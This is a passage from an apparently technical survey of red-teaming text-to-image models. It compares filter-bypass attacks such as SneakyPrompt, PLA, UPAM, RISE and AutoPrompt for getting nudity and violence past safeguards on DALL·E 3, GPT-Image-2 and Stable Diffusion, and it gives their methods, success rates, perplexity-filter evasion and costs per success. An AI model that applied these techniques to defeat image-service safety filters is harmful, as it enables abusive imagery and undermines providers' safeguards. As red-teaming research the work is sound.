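The nudity prompts were only 16 tokens long, so the count must include added text or repeated edits. The researchers also padded some prompts with unrelated words, which helps to get past filters. For nudity, the process was closer to a query-only loop run by hand, starting from a Ring-A-Bell prompt. The violence prompts needed far less work on every service except DALL·E 2. Hsu and colleagues attribute DALL·E 2's resistance to its filtered training data and its checks on both prompts and images.

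Yang and colleagues tested whether SneakyPrompt needs the target's encoder. On Stable Diffusion with its built-in filter, the bypass rate was 100% with either the target's encoder or a different one. SneakyPrompt averaged 9.60 queries with the target's encoder and 9.51 with the other. The images matched the intended content slightly better with the target's encoder, with an FID (a measure of the difference between two sets of images) of 97.25, compared with 108.31 for the other.

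SneakyPrompt uses its surrogate only to score the images that the target returns. The surrogate needs to recognize a French horn in a picture, but it doesn't have to process prompts as the target does. The test is therefore weak evidence that prompts a tester prepares entirely offline would transfer.

Another version of SneakyPrompt is closer to the mixed approach. It compares the embeddings of the new and original prompts offline, and sends a prompt to the target only when the two are close enough. This cut the average number of queries from 9.51 to 2.18, while the bypass rate fell only to 96.42%. But comparing embeddings on the surrogate predicted the image less well than checking the image itself. The FID rose to 149.21, and prompts that had worked once worked again only 55.25% of the time, compared with 69.35% for the standard version.

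### What happened to ready-made prompts in 2026

DREAM, a method from 2025, optimizes a whole distribution of prompts instead of editing them one at a time. Its developers released their prompts as a test set for image services. Kharlapenko and colleagues took 2,048 of them, all prepared on Stable Diffusion 1.5, half with a text filter and half with an image filter. On DALL·E 3, about 16 prompts (0.8%) succeeded according to the Gemini judge, without human confirmation. None worked on GPT-Image-2. If all 2,048 were tested there, the true success rate for prompts like these is probably below 0.15%.

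P4D's prompts were strictly selected and the two studies used different judges, so their results don't show that DALL·E 3 became ten times harder to attack after the P4D test. Poor transfer may not be the main reason for DREAM's low rate either. SneakyPrompt searched on DALL·E 3 directly and still scored 0% in the same audit, so the service was hard to attack even without a stand-in.

Strategies for writing prompts may carry over to another target better than finished prompts do. Kharlapenko and colleagues report that the strategies RISE discovers can serve as a starting point for a search on a different target.

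### Newer models read prompts differently

Most of the early transfer results come from models that encode prompts with CLIP or a similar encoder. Many newer open models use language models alongside CLIP or in its place.

| Model | Text encoder |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP |
| SDXL | Two CLIP-type encoders |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Two CLIP-type encoders and the language model T5-XXL |
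| FLUX.2 [dev] | Mistral Small, a language model that also reads images |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Qwen3-VL, a language model that also reads images |

Black Forest Labs (2025) says FLUX.2's Mistral model has 24 billion parameters. *Welcome FLUX.2* (Xu, Gu and colleagues) identifies it as version 3.1 and the only text encoder, but instructions from Black Forest Labs name version 3.2. A tester who wants an exact match should check the downloaded files. The same instructions recommend "prompt upsampling", in which a language model expands the prompt before the image model draws it, so rewriting is now common in open models too. The information on Qwen-Image-2.0 comes from *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhao, 2026).

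The change affects some searches more than others. PEZ compares a prompt's embedding with a picture's, which works because CLIP's training put texts and images in the same space. An ordinary language model's embeddings can't be compared with a picture's in this way. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion compare one text with another, so a tester could rebuild their objectives around any encoder with open weights. Gradient searches over tokens also work on language models; in 2023, Zou and colleagues used one to attack open chatbots and found prompts that worked on closed ones too.

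Three results on newer image models do not measure how well a new token search would work against those models' encoders. *TEA* tested FLUX.1-dev with existing MMA-Diffusion prompts, *FlowErase-OPD* used existing Ring-A-Bell prompts, and JANUS attacked Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a query-only loop.

Even a small change of encoder can affect some attacks much more than others. *PLA* (Lyu, Liu et al.) tested several attacks on both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Ring-A-Bell's average success rate on nudity prompts fell from 50.53% to 27.53%, but MMA-Diffusion's fell only from 77.76% to 73.30%.

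### Training with gradients that the service doesn't provide

A tester can use open models without relying on finished prompts to transfer to the target. PLA and a similar method, UPAM, train a prompt-writing network by querying the target. The target provides no gradient, but the tester controls the network, so they can adjust its parameters slightly, send the new prompts and see how the results change.

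#### PLA

PLA first has an open model without safeguards, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, draw a reference picture from the original prompt. A small trainable network and a language model (BERT or T5) then write a new prompt for the target. CLIP compares the returned image with both the original prompt and the reference picture:

$$L=\big[1-\cos(\text{prompt},\text{image})\big]+\big[1-\cos(\text{reference},\text{image})\big]$$

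Like DiffZOO, PLA estimates the gradient from the difference in loss between two opposite nudges, but it nudges all of the network's parameters at once in a random direction. Suppose that after one nudge the target returns an image of a French horn with similarities of 0.25 to the prompt and 0.70 to the reference, so the loss is 1.05. After the opposite nudge, the similarities are 0.20 and 0.60, and the loss is 1.20. The first loss is lower, so the parameters should move in the direction of the first nudge.

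If the target blocks both prompts, it returns two black images with the same loss, so the estimated gradient is zero. PLA then carries over part of the previous gradient. If there isn't one yet, it replaces the black images with random noise, which makes the two losses differ. That difference contains no information about the target, so the first step is effectively random.

Both fixes raised PLA's success rate on SDXL. With four images per prompt, it succeeded on 95.37% of nudity prompts, compared with 78.33% without the noise and 58.44% with the standard gradient estimate. Removing the open model's reference picture lowered success on Safe Latent Diffusion from 93.41% to 74.66%.

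Lyu and colleagues also tested two online services with 20 nudity prompts and 20 violence prompts. Six people judged the images, and a prompt counted as a success if any of its four images did.

| Attack | DALL·E 3, nudity | DALL·E 3, violence | Stability.ai, nudity | Stability.ai, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 26.97% | 51.31% | 31.27% | 46.24% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 28.02% | 24.76% | 44.03% | 40.81% |
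| MMA-Diffusion | 28.72% | 25.80% | 46.89% | 42.57% |
| PLA with BERT | 45.09% | 36.77% | 62.15% | 55.68% |
| PLA with T5 | 38.22% | 51.98% | 54.83% | 69.70% |

PLA has the highest rate in every column, but with 20 prompts, its lead over MMA-Diffusion for nudity on DALL·E 3 amounts to about three prompts. For violence on DALL·E 3, Ring-A-Bell nearly matched PLA, though its search doesn't query the service. Averaging six people's verdicts on 20 prompts should give multiples of about 0.83 percentage points, but most of these figures aren't multiples of that, so they must involve some further averaging.

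These rates are hard to reconcile with other tests of DALL·E 3. Cao and colleagues found that less than 1% of Ring-A-Bell's images succeeded. Here, at least one of four images succeeded for 26.97% of the nudity prompts, so at least 6.7% of the images for those prompts succeeded. The human judges may have counted milder images as successes, or the service may have changed between the tests.

#### UPAM

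Peng, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, designed UPAM to learn even when the target refuses everything. UPAM adds a small set of trainable weights, $\psi$, to a frozen language model. It tries $N$ variations of these weights, all at distance $r$ from the current ones, and averages the directions that get past the filters:

$$g_{\text{pass}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi(\psi+r z_n)\,z_n$$

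Each $z_n$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\Phi$ is 1 if the target returns an image and 0 if it refuses. If every variation fails, UPAM increases $r$ and tries again.

Suppose there are only two weights and UPAM tries four directions. The target returns an image for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but refuses for (−1, 0) and (0, −1). With refusals counted as zero, the average is (0.25, 0.25), so UPAM increases both weights. This calculation doesn't use the content of the images.

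A prompt that passes easily is often harmless, so UPAM next moves back towards the point where refusals begin. It then estimates a second gradient, $g_{\text{match}}$, from a loss like PLA's, and removes the part that might lead back to refusals:

$$g=g_{\text{match}}-\frac{g_{\text{pass}}\cdot g_{\text{match}}}{\|g_{\text{pass}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{pass}}$$

If $g_{\text{match}}$ is (0.3, −0.2), the result is (0.25, −0.25), which is perpendicular to $g_{\text{pass}}$. UPAM can then improve the picture with about the same chance of getting past the filters.

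A version that uses fewer queries does most of its training on open models. It trains on one group of models and stops when its results on a second group no longer improve, which should keep it from overfitting to the first. It then makes ten training queries to the target. The open models may be less varied than the design requires, since most are versions of Stable Diffusion or programs for running it.

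One set of tests used harmless targets, such as kites, pizzas and teddy bears, which the researchers' filters treated as forbidden. An image counted as a success if a separate model picked the correct description from 100 options. The table gives the results for three targets.

| Target | SneakyPrompt | UPAM, ten training queries | UPAM, full training on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | 12.68% | 23.40% | 38.56% (173 queries) |
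| DALL·E 2 | 14.77% | 25.08% | 40.71% (168 queries) |
| Imagen | 11.61% | 19.84% | 36.63% (172 queries) |

Preparing on open models reduced training queries by more than 90% but also reduced successes by about 40%. The comparison with SneakyPrompt is less reliable. Peng and colleagues report that SneakyPrompt used 344 to 453 queries per prompt, but its published settings limit it to 60, so they must have run it or counted queries differently.

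The target names are also misleading, because Peng and colleagues queried released models with comparable performance instead of the commercial services. The ten-query result therefore shows transfer from one group of open models to another, behind a word list and image checker that the researchers added themselves.

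## Judging whether the prompts found are readable

Some attacks find prompts containing gibberish that nobody would write by accident. For example, "thwif" got a request for a cat past the filter in SneakyPrompt, and "rwby migration reed mone" changed the generated image from a car to a bird. Many papers treat such gibberish as a weakness of an attack, but how much readability matters depends on what the test is for.

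### Where the gibberish comes from

Most token searches produce strange text because their objectives don't reward ordinary English. PEZ, P4D and Ring-A-Bell score a prompt by its embedding or by its effect on a noise prediction. Only a tiny share of possible token sequences are phrases a person might write, so the best-scoring sequence is unlikely to be among them. Projection doesn't help because it doesn't check whether neighboring tokens fit together.

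A language model learns from human text which words tend to follow others, and it writes a prompt by choosing likely words one after another. Loops such as FLIRT and RPG-RT therefore produce sentences from the start, and feedback from the target only changes which sentences they produce.

This difference does not always match whether a method has access to the weights. SneakyPrompt only queries the model, but it builds its replacement words from fragments. In Yang and colleagues' cat-and-dog demonstration, "mowwly" stood for a cat and "legrfy" for a dog. The words around them stayed the same, so a reader can guess that a "legrfy" lying on a sofa is some kind of animal. P4D-K uses gradients, but it keeps the original sentence and inserts tokens into it, which Chin and colleagues say makes its prompts easier to interpret than P4D-N's.

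#### SAGE: a gradient search that writes English

Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, combined gradients with a language model. Their method, SAGE, looks for ordinary sentences that an image model gets wrong:

1. Start with "A photo of a cat".
2. Have the language model LLaMA propose at least 100 words that could come next.
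3. Use gradients to find an embedding that makes the cat disappear from the picture, while keeping it close to the embedding of a proposed word.
4. Add the closest proposed word to the prompt and go back to step 2, for up to ten words.

Step 3 also optimizes an embedding for the following word, because a word that does little by itself may make the next one more effective.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, human evaluators judged that 59.8% of SAGE's searches found a failing prompt. A simpler search, which tried all of LLaMA's suggestions and kept the one with the lowest classifier score, succeeded 6.4% of the time. SAGE also used a more robust set of classifiers, so gradients may not explain the whole gap. In these failures, the model left out something the prompt asked for, such as a cat, rather than producing a forbidden image, but they show that a white-box search can produce readable text.

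### Measuring readability with perplexity

The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability. For a prompt of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives each token after reading the ones before it.

If the tokens in a four-token prompt have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. If an odd token with a probability of 1/16,384 replaces the second one and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 32.

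If the same prompt had 16 more ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be only about 6. A short piece of gibberish can therefore go unnoticed in a long prompt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 report on protecting Google's Gemini models, describes a remedy called windowed perplexity, which averages over short stretches of text. This should work well for prompts like SneakyPrompt's, where most of the sentence is normal.

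#### What it misses

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not whether a person can understand it. Many people write image prompts as lists of subjects, styles and artists' names, and a language model can rate these as unnatural. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that a gibberish detector flagged 51% of the human-written I2P prompts in their test. The I2P prompts had an average perplexity of 505, compared with 569 to 653 for prompts from their own language-model loop and 4,736 for Ring-A-Bell's.

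The perplexity score also depends on the language model that calculates it. When Peng and colleagues switched from GPT-2 to Flan-T5-Small, SneakyPrompt's perplexity rose from 1,457 to 1,585 and UPAM's from 658 to 824, though the ranking of the nine methods barely changed. A perplexity score is therefore hard to interpret without the original prompts' score under the same model.

### How the methods compare

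Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of prompts from four query-only or encoder-based methods. In their own method, JailFuzzer, a vision-language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt and a language model picks the most promising version each time. The table gives the range of average perplexities across 13 combinations of open models and safety filters.

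| Method | How it changes the prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| JailFuzzer | Rewrites it with language models | 28–39 |
| DACA | Splits it into harmless-looking descriptions with a language model | 38–80 |
| SneakyPrompt | Replaces some words with token strings | 338–1,147 |
| Ring-A-Bell | Builds a new token string | 4,985–87,553 |

The gaps are much too large to come from the choice of scoring model. But JailFuzzer started from full sentences written by ChatGPT, which probably helped keep its scores low. Starting from keyword-style user prompts could give much higher scores without making the results harder for a person to read.

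DACA shows another limit of the measure, because its prompts are fluent but an ordinary user is unlikely to write one. They describe the elements of a picture one by one and can be so long that Dong and colleagues had to shorten their example to fit it in a table.

Human ratings can capture more than perplexity, but few studies include them. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, asked three trained annotators to judge 3,520 prompt-image pairs. An attack counted as successful only if the prompt looked harmless and the image was harmful. On the FLUX model, all three annotators judged the paper's loop, AdvPIE, successful in 2% of cases, two of the three did in 11%, and at least one did in 37%.

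AdvPIE did better than three other loops, but the annotators disagreed a lot, even after discussing practice examples. The study also combines the two judgments into one rate, so a reader can't tell how often the prompts themselves looked harmless. Looking harmless is also different from being readable, since a clear request for a violent picture is readable.

### Can a filter block unnatural prompts?

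A service can reject any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, but it is hard to choose one that catches gibberish without blocking too many real users. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets the threshold just high enough to let all the original prompts through. A filter could instead allow a small rate of false alarms, but even a 1% rate would block 10,000 of every million harmless prompts.

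*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) reports testing a filter on attacks that make chatbots write excessively long answers. The filter, calibrated on 735 real user prompts with a false-alarm rate of 1%, caught every successful attack made of random text and about two thirds of those written by a language model. So having a language model write the prompts doesn't guarantee that they will pass such a filter.

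On image systems, perplexity filters do worse against readable attacks. Dong and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity among their 200 starting prompts. JailFuzzer still got past the defenses every time, and its average number of queries rose only from 7.04 to 7.76. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) tested a perplexity filter against an attack that spreads a request over several messages. With a threshold of 400, the filter did about as well as random guessing, and with a threshold of 1,000, it missed more than 80% of the unsafe prompts.

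According to the report on Gemini, perplexity filters should work only against text that people can't interpret, and they may raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. Lists of art styles and camera settings could cause the same problem for an image service.

#### Searching with the filter in mind

An attacker can also make perplexity part of the search. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPrompt*, have a language model add an ending to a harmless prompt, one token at a time. The search minimizes

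$$-\ell_{\text{align}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{per}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{align}}$ measures how closely the image matches the banned content, $\ell_{\text{per}}$ is the sum of $-\ln p$ over the tokens in the ending, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of readability. A separate penalty discourages words on a banned list.

Their main test used a banned-word list rather than a perplexity filter. For nudity on Erased Stable Diffusion, AutoPrompt succeeded on 61.5% of prompts, P4D's two variants together on 41.5%, and Ring-A-Bell on 2%. Gibberish can therefore get past a word list if it contains none of the listed words. P4D outperformed AutoPrompt in some other tests, including violence on a model protected by the erasure method Receler (67.24% to 43.97%).

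AutoPrompt's lead is also partly due to a handwritten phrase added to each prompt. Adding that phrase without any search succeeded on 32% of the nudity prompts against Erased Stable Diffusion.

### What readable prompts are good for

A tester who only wants to know whether a filter will block the prompts should run the filter and count the prompts that get through. Perplexity is a poor substitute, because a service may use a different kind of check or none at all. Perplexity is also irrelevant to a downloaded model whose user has removed the filters.

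Readable prompts make it easier to find out why a model fails. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually works on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but SAGE found that 97% of the images for "A photo of a cat fighting fish" contained no cat. The model seems to treat "fighting fish" as a type of fish. For "a cat tracking bears", 96% of the images had no cat. The failure rate for "a cat chasing dogs" was 66%, and replacing "chasing" with "playing with" lowered it to 29%.

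A developer can test explanations like these by changing one word at a time. Liu and colleagues used this method to study ten kinds of failure, including actions, numbers, viewpoints and parts of objects. They also compared Stable Diffusion with DeepFloyd, an image model that uses a language model as its text encoder. When a prompt depended on the relationship between a noun and a verb, as in "a cat drawing a flower", the failure rate was 90.4% on Stable Diffusion and 26.5% on DeepFloyd. For unusual actions, the rates were closer, at 66.3% and 50.1%. This suggests that a better text encoder would fix many of the noun-verb failures but fewer of the failures with unusual actions, although the two models also differ in other ways.

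A developer can learn much less from an invented word. Blocking "mowwly" would stop one prompt, but the developer still wouldn't know which other strings produce a cat.

Readability also matters for judging whether ordinary users could type the prompt, as in ART, which addresses accidental exposure. But a readable prompt may still be one that nobody would write, like DACA's long descriptions.

### Do unreadable prompts matter?

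Komaei Koma and colleagues think that attacks producing gibberish prompts assume an unrealistic threat, because even simple safeguards could detect such prompts. Chin and colleagues disagree because they think no prompt, however unlikely, should produce forbidden images. They note that OpenAI has acknowledged it can't foresee every misuse of its technology, and they cite their Midjourney result as evidence that the risk is realistic.

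The Midjourney result is weak evidence about pure gibberish, because the prompts came from P4D-K. But the broader argument is sound for deliberate misuse. An attacker can copy a prompt from someone else or run the search themselves, so they don't need to understand the prompt or think of it unaided.

I expect the stricter standard to apply to a developer who claims to have erased a concept such as the French horn, because a single meaningless string that makes the model generate one again disproves the claim, whatever the string's perplexity.

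A test of a filtered service should count an unreadable prompt only if it gets through the complete system, since testing without the text filter will overstate the risk. A study of accidental exposure should exclude unreadable prompts.

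## Counting the cost of each search

A white-box search mostly uses computing time on the tester's own hardware, while a query-only loop mostly uses paid requests to a service. To compare them, a tester can divide the total cost by the number of confirmed successes:

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{F+n\,u}{n\,p}=\frac{F}{n\,p}+\frac{u}{p}$$

- $F$ is the cost of one-time work, such as setting up the test or finding a general strategy.
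- $n$ is the number of prompts tested.
- $u$ is the cost of handling one prompt, including the search, the images and the judging.
- $p$ is the share of prompts that people confirm as successes.

If a method searches separately for every prompt, most of its effort is in $u$, and testing more prompts doesn't much reduce the effort per success. If it finds a reusable strategy, most of the effort may be in $F$, which matters less as $n$ grows.

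### Computing time

Zhang and colleagues timed two white-box attacks on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. UnlearnDiffAtk took an average of 26.29 minutes per prompt and P4D took 34.70, so the 142 nudity prompts would take about 62 and 82 hours. The detector flagged images for 108 prompts with UnlearnDiffAtk and 99 with P4D, or 35 and 50 minutes per flagged prompt. Those counts include 29 prompts that produced flagged images without any attack, and excluding them from the counts raises the averages to 47 and 70 minutes.

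Running the denoising network takes nearly all of this time. UnlearnDiffAtk makes about 2,000 updates per prompt (40 at each of 50 time steps). Each update runs the network forwards to predict the noise, then backwards to get the gradient. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one, so an update takes about as long as three forward passes. P4D adds a fourth, through the ordinary model, so each of its updates should take about 33% longer. In this test its total running time was 32% longer, so the two attacks probably made the same number of updates.

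The 3,000 updates that Chin and colleagues used for P4D would take about 52 minutes on the same card. They also checked progress every 50 updates, which adds 60 images per prompt, or 1,500 denoising steps.

The time per success also depends on the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk took 31.32 minutes per prompt on erased objects, or about 26 hours for 50 prompts. For churches, 30 prompts succeeded, which averages 52 minutes per success, while for garbage trucks only 12 did, which averages more than two hours.

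#### Cheaper searches

Encoder-only searches save most of this time, but they can succeed less often. Chin and colleagues ran PEZ, an encoder-only search, on the same nudity prompts as P4D-N. Against the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, PEZ succeeded on 24.51% and P4D-N on 25.67%, a difference of about two prompts. Against Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), PEZ succeeded on 12.47%, about a quarter of P4D-N's 50.65%.

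Encoder-only searches can still take a lot of compute. Ring-A-Bell's genetic algorithm keeps a population of 200 prompts for 3,000 generations, which could mean up to 600,000 passes through the encoder for each prompt it produces.

Random text may need less computing than any other attack. Zhang and colleagues allowed 40 random tries per prompt and succeeded on 82 of the 142 prompts. At 25 steps per image and two noise predictions per step, 40 images take 2,000 forward passes, about a third of UnlearnDiffAtk's computing. By this estimate, random text takes about 15 minutes per success, while the 26 extra successes from UnlearnDiffAtk take about 1.6 hours each.

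Returns also fall when a tester repeats a search with new settings. P4D-N with 32 tokens succeeded on 59% of 361 prompts against ESD. Adding runs with 8 and 16 tokens took 722 more searches and raised the success rate to 77.91%, a gain of about 68 prompts.

### Memory on newer models

A white-box search needs at least enough memory to hold the model's weights, which take two bytes per parameter at the usual 16-bit precision. The search doesn't change the weights, so it avoids the extra copies that training requires, but it still has to store intermediate results for the backward pass.

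| Model | Parameters: denoising network + text encoder | Weights for UnlearnDiffAtk | Weights for P4D, with a second denoising network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.86 billion + 0.12 billion | 2 GB | 4 GB |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 32 billion + 24 billion | 112 GB | 176 GB |

FLUX.2's text encoder alone would fill the 48 GB of memory on an A6000. An H200, a data-center card with 141 GB, could hold the weights for UnlearnDiffAtk, but P4D would need two H200s. Storing the weights at lower precision would reduce the memory needed but might make the gradient less accurate.

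Running time also grows, because FLUX.2's denoising network is about 37 times the size of the older one. If time grew in proportion, a search that took 26 minutes would take about 16 hours on a card of the same speed. An H200 is several times faster than an A6000, so the search should take less time than that, but testing 142 prompts would still take a long time.

### Queries

A loop may need very few queries against an easy target. SneakyPrompt, the word-replacing loop of Yang and colleagues, averaged 9.51 queries per prompt against Stable Diffusion's image filter, compared with 1,094 for brute force. On DALL·E 2, it averaged 24.49 queries and succeeded 57.15% of the time. Each success therefore took about 43 queries if that average includes failed searches, or about 70 if it covers only successful ones and every failure used all 60 attempts.

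RISE needs many more calls up front. Kharlapenko and colleagues allowed 2,500 calls for a first stage that finds strategies and 1,500 for a second that uses the best five. Their headline success rate of 13% is for DALL·E 3 and covers only the second stage. At three calls per prompt, 1,500 calls test 500 prompts, and 13.33% of those is about 67 successes. That is 23 calls per success, or 60 including the first stage.

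The search stage also produced successes, including about 43 on DALL·E 3. Counting these lowers the number of calls per success to 36. The table shows the same calculation for all three targets on which RISE completed both stages.

| Target | Confirmed successes, second stage | Calls per success, second stage only | Including the search calls | Including the search calls and successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
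| DALL·E 3 | 67 | 23 | 60 | 36 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 47 | 32 | 84 | 42 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 16 | 92 | 245 | 138 |

A paper could honestly report any of the last three columns, so a reader comparing query counts needs to know which one it used. None of these columns includes the failed pilot runs that Kharlapenko and colleagues mention.

### The loop's other costs

A query-only loop may also need powerful hardware. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran RISE's prompt writer, a 32-billion-parameter language model, on four H200 GPUs, though its weights take about 64 GB and could fit on one.

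They don't report running times because these depend on the service. OpenAI says that complex image prompts can take up to two minutes. At that speed, 4,000 calls would take at most about nine hours with 15 requests running at once, not counting retries and rate limits. Running four H200 cards for that long would use about 36 H200-hours.

Every returned image also needs a judge call, and people must review what the judge flags. On DALL·E 3, they would review about 1.8 flagged prompts for each one they confirmed, and on GPT-Image-2 about 1.5. Kharlapenko and colleagues first wrote their criteria and labeled about 1,300 images to check the judge. At 30 seconds per image, the labeling would take one person about 11 hours. This preparation does not grow with the number of searches, and much of it carries over to later tests.

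UnlearnDiffAtk's reported successes have had no such review. If people confirmed only half of the 108 flagged prompts, the time per success would double from 35 to 70 minutes.

### Converting to money

OpenAI charges 30 dollars per million image output tokens for its current image models, and its *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* page gives the same rate for GPT-Image-2. *GPT Image 2 low vs medium vs high* (Joe, 2026) lists the resulting price per image in April 2026 as 0.6 cents at low quality, 5.3 cents at medium and 21.1 cents at high. A full RISE run of 4,000 calls would cost 24, 212 or 844 dollars. The quality setting could also affect the success rate, so low quality may not give the lowest cost per success.

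A developer's forum post, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview*, quotes Google's price for Nano Banana 2 as 60 dollars per million image output tokens. A picture about 1,000 pixels wide costs around 6.7 cents, so 4,000 calls would cost about 268 dollars. DALL·E 3 has been retired and has no current price.

Rental prices for graphics cards vary between providers. The table below assumes $1 an hour for an A6000 and $3 an hour for an H200. These are round numbers for illustration, and readers can replace them with real quotes.

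| Item | UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD | RISE on GPT-Image-2, medium quality |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 62 A6000-hours | Up to 36 H200-hours |
| Paid queries | None | 4,000 |
| Judge calls | At least 142, run locally | Up to 4,000 |
| Prompts for people to review | 108 | About 45 |
| Successes | 108 flagged, unconfirmed | About 29 confirmed |
| Computing and image bill | 62 dollars | Up to about 320 dollars |
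| Cost per success | 0.58 dollars | Up to about 11 dollars |

The table leaves out judge fees and staff time, which could easily exceed the costs it lists. Paying one person for a day of setup would cost more than all of UnlearnDiffAtk's computing.

The image bill is calculated as if the tester pays for every call, but a service may not charge for a prompt it rejects before generating an image. OpenAI's error messages can now show whether the prompt or the finished image triggered the block, so a tester can count the two kinds of block separately.

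UnlearnDiffAtk attacked an old open model with one erased concept and can't run on GPT-Image-2, so the difference in cost per success doesn't show that white-box search is 19 times more efficient.

### What changes the ranking

The number of prompts matters most for methods that start with a large one-time search. If RISE's strategies kept working at the same rate on DALL·E 3, using them on 50 prompts would take about 400 calls per success, including the search. With 5,000 prompts, that would fall to 26. UnlearnDiffAtk would take about 35 minutes per flagged prompt either way, since each prompt needs its own search.

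A tester who wants only one counterexample can stop at the first success. For UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD, that should take about 35 minutes of computing on average. For RISE on GPT-Image-2, the average success rate during the search stage implies about 200 calls, though early strategies probably do worse than later ones.

Reusing prompts can reduce the searching that either family requires. SneakyPrompt's reused prompts bypass Stable Diffusion's image filter about 69% of the time, so another picture takes about 1.4 queries, compared with 9.5 for a new search. Chin and colleagues found that 37.28% of P4D-N's working prompts succeeded on all four of their safeguarded models, so one search can sometimes produce a prompt that works on several models.

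Reuse helps for only a limited time on a commercial service, because the provider can shut the model down, whereas a saved copy of an open model has no such deadline. OpenAI will shut down GPT-Image-2 on February 10, 2027, less than ten months after the date of the current version, and in most cases promises only three months' notice for image models.

Stricter moderation can greatly increase the number of calls a search requires. In Kharlapenko and colleagues' tests, collecting training data for FGPI took 28 calls per violation under loose moderation and 517 under strict moderation.

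If a search never succeeds, the tester can only estimate a lower bound on the average number of attempts per success. After $N$ independent failures, that bound is about $N/3$ at 95% confidence, or about 680 attempts for the 2,048 DREAM prompts that failed on GPT-Image-2.

The company may also close the tester's account partway through. Companies don't publish how often this happens, but the risk grows with the number of calls. If each call had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the account, a run of 4,000 calls would have a 33% chance of being cut short, compared with 0.25% for a run of 25. A loop that needs thousands of refused requests is therefore much more likely to be interrupted than one that sends a few prepared prompts. A white-box search on a downloaded model avoids this risk, and written permission from the company should reduce it for a loop.
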